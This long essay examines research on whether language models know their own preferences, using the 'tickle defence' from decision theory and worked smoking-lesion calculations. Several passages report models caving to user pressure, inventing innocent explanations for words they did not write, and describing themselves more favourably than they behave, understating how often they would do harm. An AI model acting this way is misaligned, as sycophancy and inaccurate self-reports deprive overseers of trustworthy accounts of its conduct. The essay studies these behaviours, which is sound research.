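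People's average correlations ranged from 0.57 for films to 0.86 for homes. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the models', because the human studies averaged a separate correlation for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled all 100 characters. The models' test was also harder in one respect. People described their weights just after making 100 choices, but the models had no choices in the conversation to look back on. The study therefore tests both the timing and access requirements, and the models met both moderately well. Like the human studies, it can't detect influences outside the listed attributes, so it doesn't test the route requirement.

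### The stored-fact objection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may reflect stored knowledge rather than monitoring of the process that makes the choices, a limitation Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. While learning Macbeth's choices, a model may also have stored the fact that he likes high ceilings, as it could have from reading a biography. It could then recite the fact without examining how it chooses.

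For the tickle defence, a stored fact, like a smoker's memory, is good enough as long as it is true, but it may go out of date. If a later fault made the model favour low ceilings without changing the stored fact, the model would still report a liking for high ceilings, and its choices would be evidence of the fault. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a milder version of this problem. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour helped it predict that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it used to behave.

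*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and tracked them during training. After 1,000 steps, the preferences behind the largest model's choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with those preferences at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. So for much of its training, the model acted on preferences it could barely report. Two smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

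Atkinson and colleagues also compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, each pair containing one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. They estimated how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions matched more closely in the accurate reporters, which averaged 0.34 on a scale where 1 is an exact match, than in the inaccurate ones, which averaged 0.08. This suggests that accurate reports come partly from the same components as the choices. If so, a fault that changed the choices might well change the reports too. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are unreliable.

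### Describing a trained disposition

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices without telling them that the choices were risky. When asked how they approached a choice between two lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated this with other models and also tested two other behaviours from the first study. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models correctly described their behaviour in 100% of answers about taking risks, 82% of answers about writing insecure code, and around 70% of answers about a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word.

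In two comparable experiments on humans, Carlson and colleagues changed how much people cared about others, and people could report the change. The models again had no choices in the conversation from which to infer their tendencies, so the models' result supports the access and timing requirements. This test is coarser than the one with Macbeth because "risk-seeking" is a one-word answer to a question with few plausible answers.

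Bozoukov and colleagues also reproduced the self-descriptions with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity. They trained one vector only to produce the risky choices, but it also made the model describe itself as risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes an earlier, similar result as a sign that the self-descriptions come at least partly from introspection. A simpler explanation is that the vector makes anything to do with risk more likely, in both choices and descriptions.

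If this simpler explanation is right, the model could still use its description to predict its choice. But the cause would affect the choice and the description separately, so the route requirement would not be met. Bozoukov and colleagues have already asked models to rate their appetite for risk from 0 to 100, so researchers could compare the choices of models that gave the same rating after different training, as with shoppers who gave French wine the same rating.

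### Training a model to explain itself

Training improved the reports of weights, and it can also improve reports about hints. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions ending in a hint such as "Hint: B". Removing the hint changed the model's answer about half the time. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

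Before training, the model was completely right only 8.9% of the time, and it rarely predicted any change. The trained copy was right 83.4% of the time, but this does not show whether it used knowledge that an outsider would lack. The original model's low score matters for the hint tests because it shows that at least one model leaves out hints even when asked about them directly. The students in the word-pair experiment did better when asked, although many seem to have been guessing.

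Training changes the copy, so strictly speaking it explains the original model and not itself. It also reports a cause, which is more than the tickle defence requires. Still, if a model could tell before answering that a hint was about to change its answer, it would already have the information that the answer would otherwise give it. In the number-sequence example from *CRoS*, two of the seven models named the hint, and both had training intended to make their answers depend on their reasoning. These are selected examples, but they suggest that researchers could train models for the route requirement as well as for access.

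### Swapped choices and swapped words

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a choice blindness test on people and on models. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI-written replies, and the next page sometimes showed them the reply they had rejected as if it were their choice. They detected 9% of the swaps. Fifteen models made similar choices and gave their reasons. They then received a friendly message congratulating them on preferring the reply they had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

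The models did far better than the people, but they could reread what they had written. A participant in the photograph experiment would also have caught every swap if she had had a written note of her choice. When Wu had the models state their choice without giving reasons, acceptance of the false claims rose significantly in four of the 15 models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim.

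Wu also described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change their minds, and they typically gave in about 91% of the time. So what a model says it prefers after choosing can depend more on the user's attitude than on its actual preference. As with people, the false claim came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't test the timing requirement.

In Cetoli's test, a program altered a model's answer to a simple factual question while the model was still writing it, replacing every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "rowboat". Across 19 open-weight models, fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been replaced. Replies that mentioned the odd word usually attributed it to a typo, a joke or the user. For example, one model apologised for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

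All 19 models still became less certain of their next words after a replacement, much as people's pupils widened after swaps they didn't report. The test was harsh because the program kept replacing words in any comment the model made about the problem. The models were also fairly small, and nobody had warned them to look for tampering. In Vogel's experiment, people who were warned missed far fewer swaps. The results show that models can invent an innocent explanation for something they didn't do, as P.S. did for the shovel, but they provide little evidence about whether a model knows what it prefers.

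### Choices that do not exist until the model answers

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives more direct evidence about timing. It showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. Every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state at that point, so the secret choice could not have differed between runs. Yet when the models later revealed their "secret" choices, the answers were spread across the ten options. Once a model had named an option, it stuck with it about 99% of the time, and its explanations supported that option.

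When the researchers wrote a particular secret choice into the conversation beforehand, the models gave it a probability of about 99.9%. So models can keep to a choice that already exists, but telling them to choose doesn't necessarily create one. This shows more clearly what was only suspected about people, that a preference may form only when they act. But the models had no reason to prefer any of the numbers, so they were more like the shoppers with identical stockings than like a smoker with a craving.

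The tickle defence can hold even if a model's choice doesn't exist until it answers. If a fault in training had affected the model's preferences, it would already have affected the probability of each of the ten answers, and a random draw would then have selected one. A model that knew those probabilities would learn nothing more about the fault from the draw, but one that didn't would learn a little about itself from every answer, like a smoker who finds out how strong her craving is by counting her cigarettes.

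## Whether language models know themselves better than outsiders do

A model can describe its preferences correctly using only information that an outsider could also have. It may be repeating what people have written about models like it, or drawing on examples of its behaviour that anyone could study. Privileged access means knowing one's own states better than an outsider could from the same behavioural evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour. Researchers test whether a model has privileged access by comparing what it says about itself with what a second model says about the first.

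The tickle defence doesn't require privileged access, since an agent can learn her desires in any way. But the common cause must be something that only some agents have, such as a lesion or a fault in training. If a model describes itself only by what models in general are like, a copy with the fault will give the same description as a copy without it. The description then can't screen off the model's choices from the fault. Comparing the model with an outsider helps show whether it knows about itself in particular.

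### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict features of their own answers. For example, they showed a model the numbers 1, 4 and 6 and asked whether its answer would be even or odd if someone asked it to continue the series. They also asked models to predict the second character of an answer, or whether they would choose the option that made more money. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning. In a separate conversation, the researchers then had the model answer the question itself and checked whether the prediction was right.

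Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and another model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The table shows how often the predictions were right on new sets of questions.

| Model to predict | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
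|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was the more capable model overall. Giving GPT-4o more than 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour made little further difference. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models could, but the weaker GPT-3.5's advantage was less than one percentage point.

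The researchers also tested whether a model's predictions about itself would change when its behaviour did. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed many of its answers, but the new training included no questions about its own behaviour. Where its answer had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. Its predictions were still wrong more often than right, but they tended to follow the change, and the tickle defence needs self-knowledge to do this when a fault alters a model's preferences.

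The models did much worse on some other questions. They did no better than guessing the most common result when predicting how long an answer would be or whether a film review they wrote would be positive. They had some success predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but an outsider did just as well. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

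Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model might work out its answer internally and then report whatever the question asks about, such as the answer's second character. This would explain the failures with long answers, which a model can't produce in a single step. It would also mean that the model learns what it would choose by going through the choice in advance. A smoker who imagines being offered a cigarette and finds herself accepting may be in the position Schwarz described, where she learns the bad news from the decision itself.

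Such a preview is more useful if it shows how likely the model is to give each answer. Llama learned to predict this to some extent, although its training examples contained only its single most likely answers. In a test about the names of animals, training reduced the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training a model to predict another one reduced the error only to 21.3. As with the secret numbers, a model that knew these probabilities exactly would have nothing more to learn from its answer.

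### Comparing a model with its near twins

GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two models are very different. A woman's twin might guess her answers better than a stranger would, without any access to her mind. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with nearly identical ones. Their 21 open models ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and some differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start training.

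The researchers gave the models pairs of similar sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence, then asked it which was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match a very similar model's, but they didn't. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities was never above 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, also found no sign of privileged access.

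This finding conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to. Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also showed little self-knowledge before training. The dispute is about why the trained models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. Binder and colleagues tested pairs of models in both directions, so one model being a better predictor overall can't explain the result. But each model might be better at predicting models that are more like it, which would make it best at predicting itself.

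Resemblance is enough for the tickle defence. If a model predicts its choice by simulating it, a fault that changes the choice should also change the simulation. A nearly identical model without the fault would get the prediction wrong.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as introspection. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). They count a model as introspecting if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Their example concerned temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

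Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, give the example of a man whose temperature is taken while he sleeps. If he is shown the thermometer when he wakes, he can say whether he has a fever, but not by introspection. They propose that a model introspects only if its way of learning about one of its internal states is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

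A repeat of the temperature test used two GPT models and two Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Their judgements were no more accurate than chance or than other models' judgements of the same sentences.

The stricter definition makes sense for anyone hoping to learn about models by asking them, since there is little point in asking a model what an outsider could find out as easily. The tickle defence doesn't require self-knowledge that meets this definition. The temperature reports would also be no use to the defence, but for different reasons: they were inaccurate, and the model had to write its sentence before it could judge the temperature.

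### Newer comparisons

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, without special training. In one task, a model had to predict the word at a given position in its answer, up to the tenth word. In another, it had to identify which of five versions of a question had produced its answer. In a third, it had to write clues from which a fresh copy of itself could guess a secret word. A fourth concerned ethical dilemmas. On average, models did better on tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks about them, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

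Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access. But they didn't compare models with nearly identical ones, so resemblance could explain the result. This is especially plausible in the clue task, because two copies of a model will associate the same words whether or not either has self-knowledge.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar advantage in explanations. The researchers tested how well a model's explanation of its answer helped other models predict its behaviour, then substituted an explanation from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every family tested. Most of the models had written reasoning to draw on, which could explain the advantage, but Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, showed it too. Here too the outsiders came from other families, so resemblance could still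 account for the advantage.

By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage. The study trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Both models improved a great deal, but neither judged claims about itself better than the other model did after training on the same data. The paper notes that earlier studies of hints disagree. Li and colleagues did find an advantage when they trained a model to predict the effect of removing a hint.

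The most discouraging results concern broad questions about conduct. *Strangers to Themselves* asked models whether they would give in to pressure, misuse a tool or lie, and compared their answers with what they did. The correlation between the two was 0.04. Showing a model the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The most advanced models showed no detectable improvement in knowledge specific to themselves.

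The models in that study also described themselves more favourably than they described AI agents in general, understating how often they would do harm. Generic descriptions like these can't help the tickle defence, because a faulty copy would give them too. The results so far suggest that models know more about a short answer they can simulate at once than about how they tend to behave.

### Inserting a concept into a model's activity

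Another way to test self-knowledge is to change a model's internal activity and ask the model whether it detects the change. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the activity in one layer when a model received the request "Tell me about bread". Lindsey then subtracted the average activity for similar requests about other words, which left a steering vector that represented bread.

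Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it. He then added the vector to its activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, said it had noticed something before it mentioned the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order mattered because a model that had already started talking about bread, for example, might have inferred from its own words that the thought had been injected.

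At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to notice anything. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and the other seven Claude models that Lindsey tested, all now old, did worse. Versions Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests sometimes raised many false alarms. Models trained only to predict text couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart.

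To check whether insertions simply make a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The insertions didn't produce more yes answers. But the explanation at the start seems to matter. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

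A 20% success rate would give the tickle defence little support. Suppose that 20% of copies of a model have a fault that makes them take a risky option 90% of the time, while normal copies take it 50% of the time. Each faulty copy has a 20% chance of noticing the fault before it chooses, and normal copies never wrongly think they have it. A copy that notices the fault learns nothing more about it from its choice. But most faulty copies notice nothing, and a copy that notices nothing should put the probability of a fault at about 26% if it takes the risk and 4% if it doesn't. If no copy could ever notice the fault, the figures would be 31% and 5%.

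### Detecting a change without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table shows the highest rates at any layer, not counting incoherent replies.

| Model | Noticed an insertion | Named the concept correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
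| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models often detected an insertion but guessed the wrong concept. About 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. These wrong guesses had no apparent connection with the inserted concepts. When the insertion stopped before the reply began, Qwen detected it almost as often but mentioned the concept much less often. Correct guesses also tended to come later in a reply than wrong ones.

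Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. A model sometimes names the right concept because inserting a concept makes the model more likely to say that word anyway. They liken this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice that something has happened and then make up the details. A smoker in a similar position would feel restless and realise that she wants a cigarette only when she reaches for the packet.

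Even the claim that the models noticed something needs care. At many layers, a model given an insertion was about as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. Insertions also evidently make some models say strange things about themselves. At one of the better layers, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It also said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported its own insertions more often than it gave either of these answers, so the effect doesn't seem to be only a tendency to agree.

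Singh and colleagues tested what sort of oddity the models were detecting. They added trials in which nothing was inserted but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as insertions. Even when offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell these prompts from insertions. The researchers couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude models, which might have done better.

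They also argue that real introspection requires a model to represent its own states as such, and that a simple alarm could produce the same reports without doing so. An alarm would be enough for the tickle defence if it showed how strongly a fault was pushing the model towards each option. An alarm that shows only that something is odd wouldn't be enough, just as a smoker might not be able to tell from feeling odd whether they were nervous or had a strong craving.

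In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, altered its activity while it processed one of them, and asked it which one. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. When the researchers made the change six layers later, it was right only 37.7% of the time.

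Rubin and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple program that reads the answer from the model's internal activity. The probe was right 98.3% of the time early in training, when the model itself was still guessing, and 99.1% at the end. Even before the model had learned anything, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The change therefore leaves an obvious trace, and the model may not need a general ability to inspect its own activity to find it. It is also doubtful that the model would count as introspecting by Song and colleagues' definition, since an outsider can get a better answer with a method that takes so little computation.

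The probe shows that a model can contain information it doesn't report. Lederman and Mahowald found the same thing in trials where the models denied noticing an insertion. In the middle layers, the odds of a yes answer were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than when nothing had been inserted. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that such signals fade sharply in the final layers. The paper suggests that training may teach models not to claim unusual abilities, but doesn't test this.

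*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers some support for that idea. Weakening a model's trained tendency to refuse requests made it detect more insertions, though it also raised more false alarms. But training on pairs of better and worse replies helps. Among public snapshots of OLMo 3.1 32B, the first that could detect insertions with almost no false alarms came after this training. A low detection rate may therefore understate what a model has registered. The experiments didn't test whether a model can use that information when it chooses, because the models weren't asked to choose anything.

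### Intentions and goals

Researchers insert concepts so that they know the right answer. But a model's goals come from its training, and noticing an inserted concept may have little to do with knowing those goals. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that some of the components used to report inserted signals are also used to report signals that arise on their own, but the overlap was only moderate. The paper leaves open whether models have privileged access without special training.

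Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles a choice blindness test and comes closer to testing knowledge of intentions. He asked a model which word came to mind as it read a sentence, but wrote the answer himself, for example "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. If he had inserted the vector for bread while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to say the word was intentional, and it sometimes invented a reason. Inserting the vector after the answer had no such effect.

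The model seems to have compared the word with a record of what it had been about to say. Participants in the photograph experiment apparently had no such record, or didn't consult it. The model's result is evidence that a model can have an intention before it acts and check it later. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. But the intention was to say a single word, and Lindsey asked about it only afterwards.

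Naphade and colleagues' study of ethical dilemmas tests the right order of events, with prediction before reasoning. They had GPT-5.2 reason through each dilemma ten times and recorded how often it chose each option. They also asked it, without reasoning, to predict what it would choose after reasoning and, separately, to choose immediately. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. The model could therefore predict, to some extent, where its reasoning would lead before it had done any.

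This may not be self-knowledge, though. Naphade and colleagues examined the internal workings of another model, Qwen3-32B, and found that asking it for a prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. They suggest that this leads to a more careful analysis. If so, the model may predict its reasoned choice well by analysing the dilemma more carefully, without examining its own values. For the tickle defence, it wouldn't matter how the model made the prediction, as long as a fault that changed the reasoned choice also changed the prediction. Naphade and colleagues didn't test this, but they could by altering a model's values and repeating the comparison.

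The studies of invented characters, such as Macbeth, remain the best evidence about goals. Atkinson and colleagues found a likely reason why Qwen3-32B acted on its trained preferences long before it could report them. Whether or not models reported accurately, reporting depended most on components in the 38th of 64 layers. Choosing depended most on the same layer in models that reported accurately, but on the 49th in models that did not.

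A model works through its layers in order, so the part that produces the report may not be able to use a preference that appears only in a later layer. Atkinson and colleagues tested this idea by training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Its reports became markedly more accurate than when they trained every layer. If the explanation is right, a fault in the later layers could change a model's choices without changing the preferences it reports beforehand.

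## What limited self-knowledge does to the tickle defence

People and language models seem to know some of their preferences well and others badly. But in Khan's derivation, an agent can drop her desires from the calculation only if she is certain of them. An agent who is fairly sure what she wants needs a different calculation, which shows how much error the tickle defence can tolerate.

### A smoker who may be wrong about her craving

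This version of the smoking example has 10,000 people instead of 1,000. Of the 2,000 people with the lesion, 1,800 crave cigarettes, as do 800 of the 8,000 without it. As before, the smoking rate is 90% among people with the craving and 10% among people without it.

This time nobody can be sure whether they have the craving. Each person's impression is right 80% of the time, whether or not they have the craving. The smoker's impression is that she has it. She is sure that on balance she would rather smoke than not, but she can't be sure whether this is because of a craving or something else, such as wanting company. The table counts everyone who shares her impression.

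| People with the impression of a craving | Total | Smokers | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, real craving | 1,440 | 1,296 | 144 |
| Lesion, no craving | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| No lesion, real craving | 640 | 576 | 64 |
| No lesion, no craving | 1,440 | 144 | 1,296 |
| Everyone | 3,560 | 2,020 | 1,540 |

Of the 2,020 smokers, 1,300 have the lesion, so she should put her probability of having it at about 0.64 if she smokes. Of the 1,540 abstainers, 180 have it, so she should put that probability at about 0.12 if she abstains. With the same values as before, smoking is worth about −5.4 and abstaining about −1.2, so evidential decision theory again recommends abstaining.

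Her act is a second clue to what she wants. Most people who abstain despite the impression (1,332 of the 1,540) have no craving. If she abstains, she learns that her impression was probably wrong, which is good news about the lesion.

A more accurate impression helps surprisingly little until it is almost perfect.

| How often the impression is right | Probability of the lesion if she smokes | Probability if she abstains | Better news |
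|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.12 | Abstaining |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.20 | Abstaining |
| 99% | 0.69 | 0.56 | Abstaining |
| 99.5% | 0.69 | 0.62 | Smoking |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | Smoking |

Smoking adds 1 to the value of the outcome and cancer subtracts 10, so smoking is better news only if the probabilities of cancer given smoking and given abstaining differ by less than 0.1. For that, people's impressions of whether they have the craving must be right about 99.3% of the time. Few people with the craving abstain, so even at 99% accuracy, about a fifth of the abstainers who think they have it don't. Real cancer is also far more than ten times as bad as a cigarette is pleasant, so realistic values would require even greater accuracy.

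However, the smoker may have more than one impression. If she has four independent impressions, each 80% accurate, and all indicate a craving, together they are as good as a single impression that is 99.6% accurate. Someone who has smoked for years could easily have this much evidence. But her impressions may not be independent. If shame makes her understate her craving today, it will probably do so tomorrow.

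The 80% in this example measures something different from the average correlation of 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of homes. The 80% is the chance that a yes-or-no answer about one craving is right. The correlation describes how well a person's answers about nine attributes followed the pattern of her fitted weights, so it doesn't show how reliably she can tell whether she has a particular desire. Even between two yes-or-no quantities, a correlation is not a rate of correct answers. In the smoking example, an impression that is right 80% of the time has a correlation of only 0.55 with the craving, and a correlation of 0.80 would require about 92% accuracy.

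### A lesion that also acts directly

Now suppose the smoker is certain that she has the craving, but the lesion also affects smoking in another way. Of people with both the lesion and the craving, 95% smoke, compared with 85% of people with the craving alone.

In the original population of 1,000, 180 people have both the lesion and the craving, of whom 171 smoke and 9 abstain. Another 80 have only the craving, of whom 68 smoke and 12 abstain. The probability that she has the lesion is therefore 171/239, or about 0.72, if she smokes, and 9/21, or about 0.43, if she abstains. Smoking has an expected value of about −6.2 and abstaining about −4.3, so abstaining is better news even though she knows exactly what she wants.

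The defence still works if the direct effect is very small. If 93% of people with the craving alone smoked, the probabilities would be 0.70 and 0.62, and smoking would be better news again. But it would be hard to show that the effect was this small. An experimenter would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 93%. Most experiments on unnoticed influences had far fewer participants, so their failure to find a direct effect would not be enough to show that the defence works.

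Descriptions of the smoking lesion often don't specify either of these things. In *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT*, an online discussion, someone asks if smokers can just check whether they enjoy smoking. The reply is that they can in some versions of the problem but not in others.

### Ideal agents

A defender of Eells can reply that decision theory is about ideal agents, who know their own minds. Huttegger takes roughly this position and idealises deliberation in order to compare the best versions of the two theories. On this view, a smoker who can't reliably judge her own craving doesn't count against evidential decision theory, just as people's mistakes in addition don't count against arithmetic.

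It isn't obvious that an ideal agent would know what she craves. Nobody thinks the smoker is irrational for not knowing whether she has the lesion. She could also be mistaken about whether she has a craving, and it is unclear why rationality should guarantee that she knows about the craving but not the lesion.

Even complete self-knowledge may not be enough. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described two similar prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. Each would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other did, but both would do better if neither confessed than if both did. Each prisoner might also fail to carry out his decision, and a slip by one is a sign that the other will slip in the same way. Armendt points out that "no amount of self-knowledge" about beliefs and desires can screen off this correlation, because the slips don't come from beliefs and desires alone.

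Sobel doubts that anyone would think two prisoners' failures to carry out their decisions were linked. A stroke or a dose of a truth drug could make one prisoner act against his decision, but there is no reason to expect the same of his partner. A link is easier to believe in the smoking example, because brain damage might well make a person worse at carrying out decisions. The ideal agent must therefore know what she wants and also be able to rely on herself to do what she decides. Huttegger's attempt to reconcile the two theories has a similar limit, because they can still disagree when an agent expects not to be fully effective at carrying out her decisions.

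Sobel's popcorn case shows a different problem. The cinema-goer is nearly sure that there is no popcorn, so she should stay in her seat, even though going to the lobby would be strong evidence that there is some. In a later version of his argument, Eells has the agent calculate which act is best, notice which way she is leaning, and recalculate until nothing changes. The first calculation favours going because of what going would indicate about the popcorn. She then becomes more confident that she will go, and therefore that there is popcorn, which makes going look even better. By the end, her act may no longer be evidence of anything, as Eells intended, but the recalculation has led her to go when she should have stayed in her seat.

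The smoker can't go wrong in this way. Smoking is better for her by 1 whether or not she has the lesion, so she must prefer to smoke once her act stops being evidence about the lesion. The cinema-goer has no option that is better in every case, so her preference depends on what she ends up believing. Even for an ideal agent, then, the tickle defence makes the two theories agree in only some of the cases that divide them.

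### Agents who are not ideal

David Lewis replied to the tickle defence in the 1981 paper where he complained about managing the news. He accepted that the defence worked for fully rational agents, if being fully rational includes knowing oneself. But he thought a decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational, and that we can sensibly ask whether it would lead them to the right choice.

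This is a good reply, and Eells can't easily reject it, because he writes in a 1985 passage quoted by Sobel that a decision theory should desirably apply to "less sophisticated agents". People who are unsure what they want still have to make decisions. If evidential decision theory gives the ideal smoker the right advice and the ordinary smoker the wrong advice, the original objection still applies to the ordinary smoker.

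Sobel suggests that a similar concern may have led Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, to try to revise it. Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose an option only if it would still look at least as good as the others if she assumed she had finally decided on it. He called such options ratifiable. Suppose the smoker has decided to smoke. If the lesion affects smoking only by affecting decisions, then among people who have decided to smoke, those who go on to smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who can't because the packet is empty. Smoking is therefore better by 1. The same is true if she has decided to abstain, so smoking is the only ratifiable option.

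Jeffrey's rule doesn't require her to know whether she has a craving. It works even if the lesion influences her decision directly, because her decision then does the screening off instead of her desire. It fails if the lesion causes slips between deciding and acting. Van Fraassen's prisoners have this problem, and by 1983 Jeffrey no longer thought that the rule solved every case. Sobel adds that following the rule can lead the cinema-goer to go to the lobby. The rule also changes evidential decision theory, whereas Eells wanted to show that the theory needed no change.

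Huttegger notes that Eells's 1982 book also tries to distinguish conscious from unconscious beliefs. The distinction helps if an unconscious desire affects an agent only by changing what she consciously wants. For example, an unconscious wish to look grown-up might make a teenager consciously want a cigarette, and she can take that conscious desire into account. But suppose the wish makes her accept a cigarette without making her feel that she wants one. Counting the wish as a desire may satisfy the route requirement, but the access requirement fails because she can't use the wish to work out what her choice means.

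Horwich argued in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (1985) that intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle whether evidential or causal decision theory is right. This is plausible if people know their desires in such cases, because both theories then recommend the same act. Poor self-knowledge weakens the argument. If the smoker's impression of her craving is right only 80% of the time, the theories differ on whether she should smoke an ordinary cigarette. Most people would presumably still think it pointless for her to abstain, and this intuition counts against evidential decision theory.

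Ahmed endorses the tickle defence, as *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* explains. His 2014 book requires only that the agent know enough about her beliefs and desires to stop her act from being further evidence about them. In the example calculated above, the required level of self-knowledge is very high. But Ahmed also thinks that an agent should take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. An evidential decision theorist who accepts that answer could also accept that a smoker who doesn't know her own desires should abstain. This is consistent, but it gives up the tickle defence's aim of avoiding that advice.

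### Using desires the agent cannot identify

A more ambitious reply changes the formula so that it no longer matters whether the agent knows her desires. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, start from the claim that nobody has complete knowledge of her own beliefs, desires and options. No one can feel the difference between being 0.523924357 confident of something and being 0.523924358 confident, for example. They propose evaluating each act with the agent's probabilities conditional on her actual beliefs, desires and options, even if she doesn't know what these are. The evidential formula becomes

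V*(A) = Σ P(K | A and D) × u(A, K)

where D is the true description of her beliefs, desires and options. They call a theory of this kind self-confident, because it has her act as if she were sure of D.

They defend the change with an example about a bet. Jane gives rain a probability of one half, but she thinks there is only an even chance that this is her real opinion. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if one half isn't her real opinion and costs her $1 if it is. The bet is worth 50 cents to her on average under the ordinary formula, so she takes it. But one half is her real opinion, so anyone in exactly her state of mind would lose. She would refuse the bet under the self-confident formula, which uses her actual opinion.

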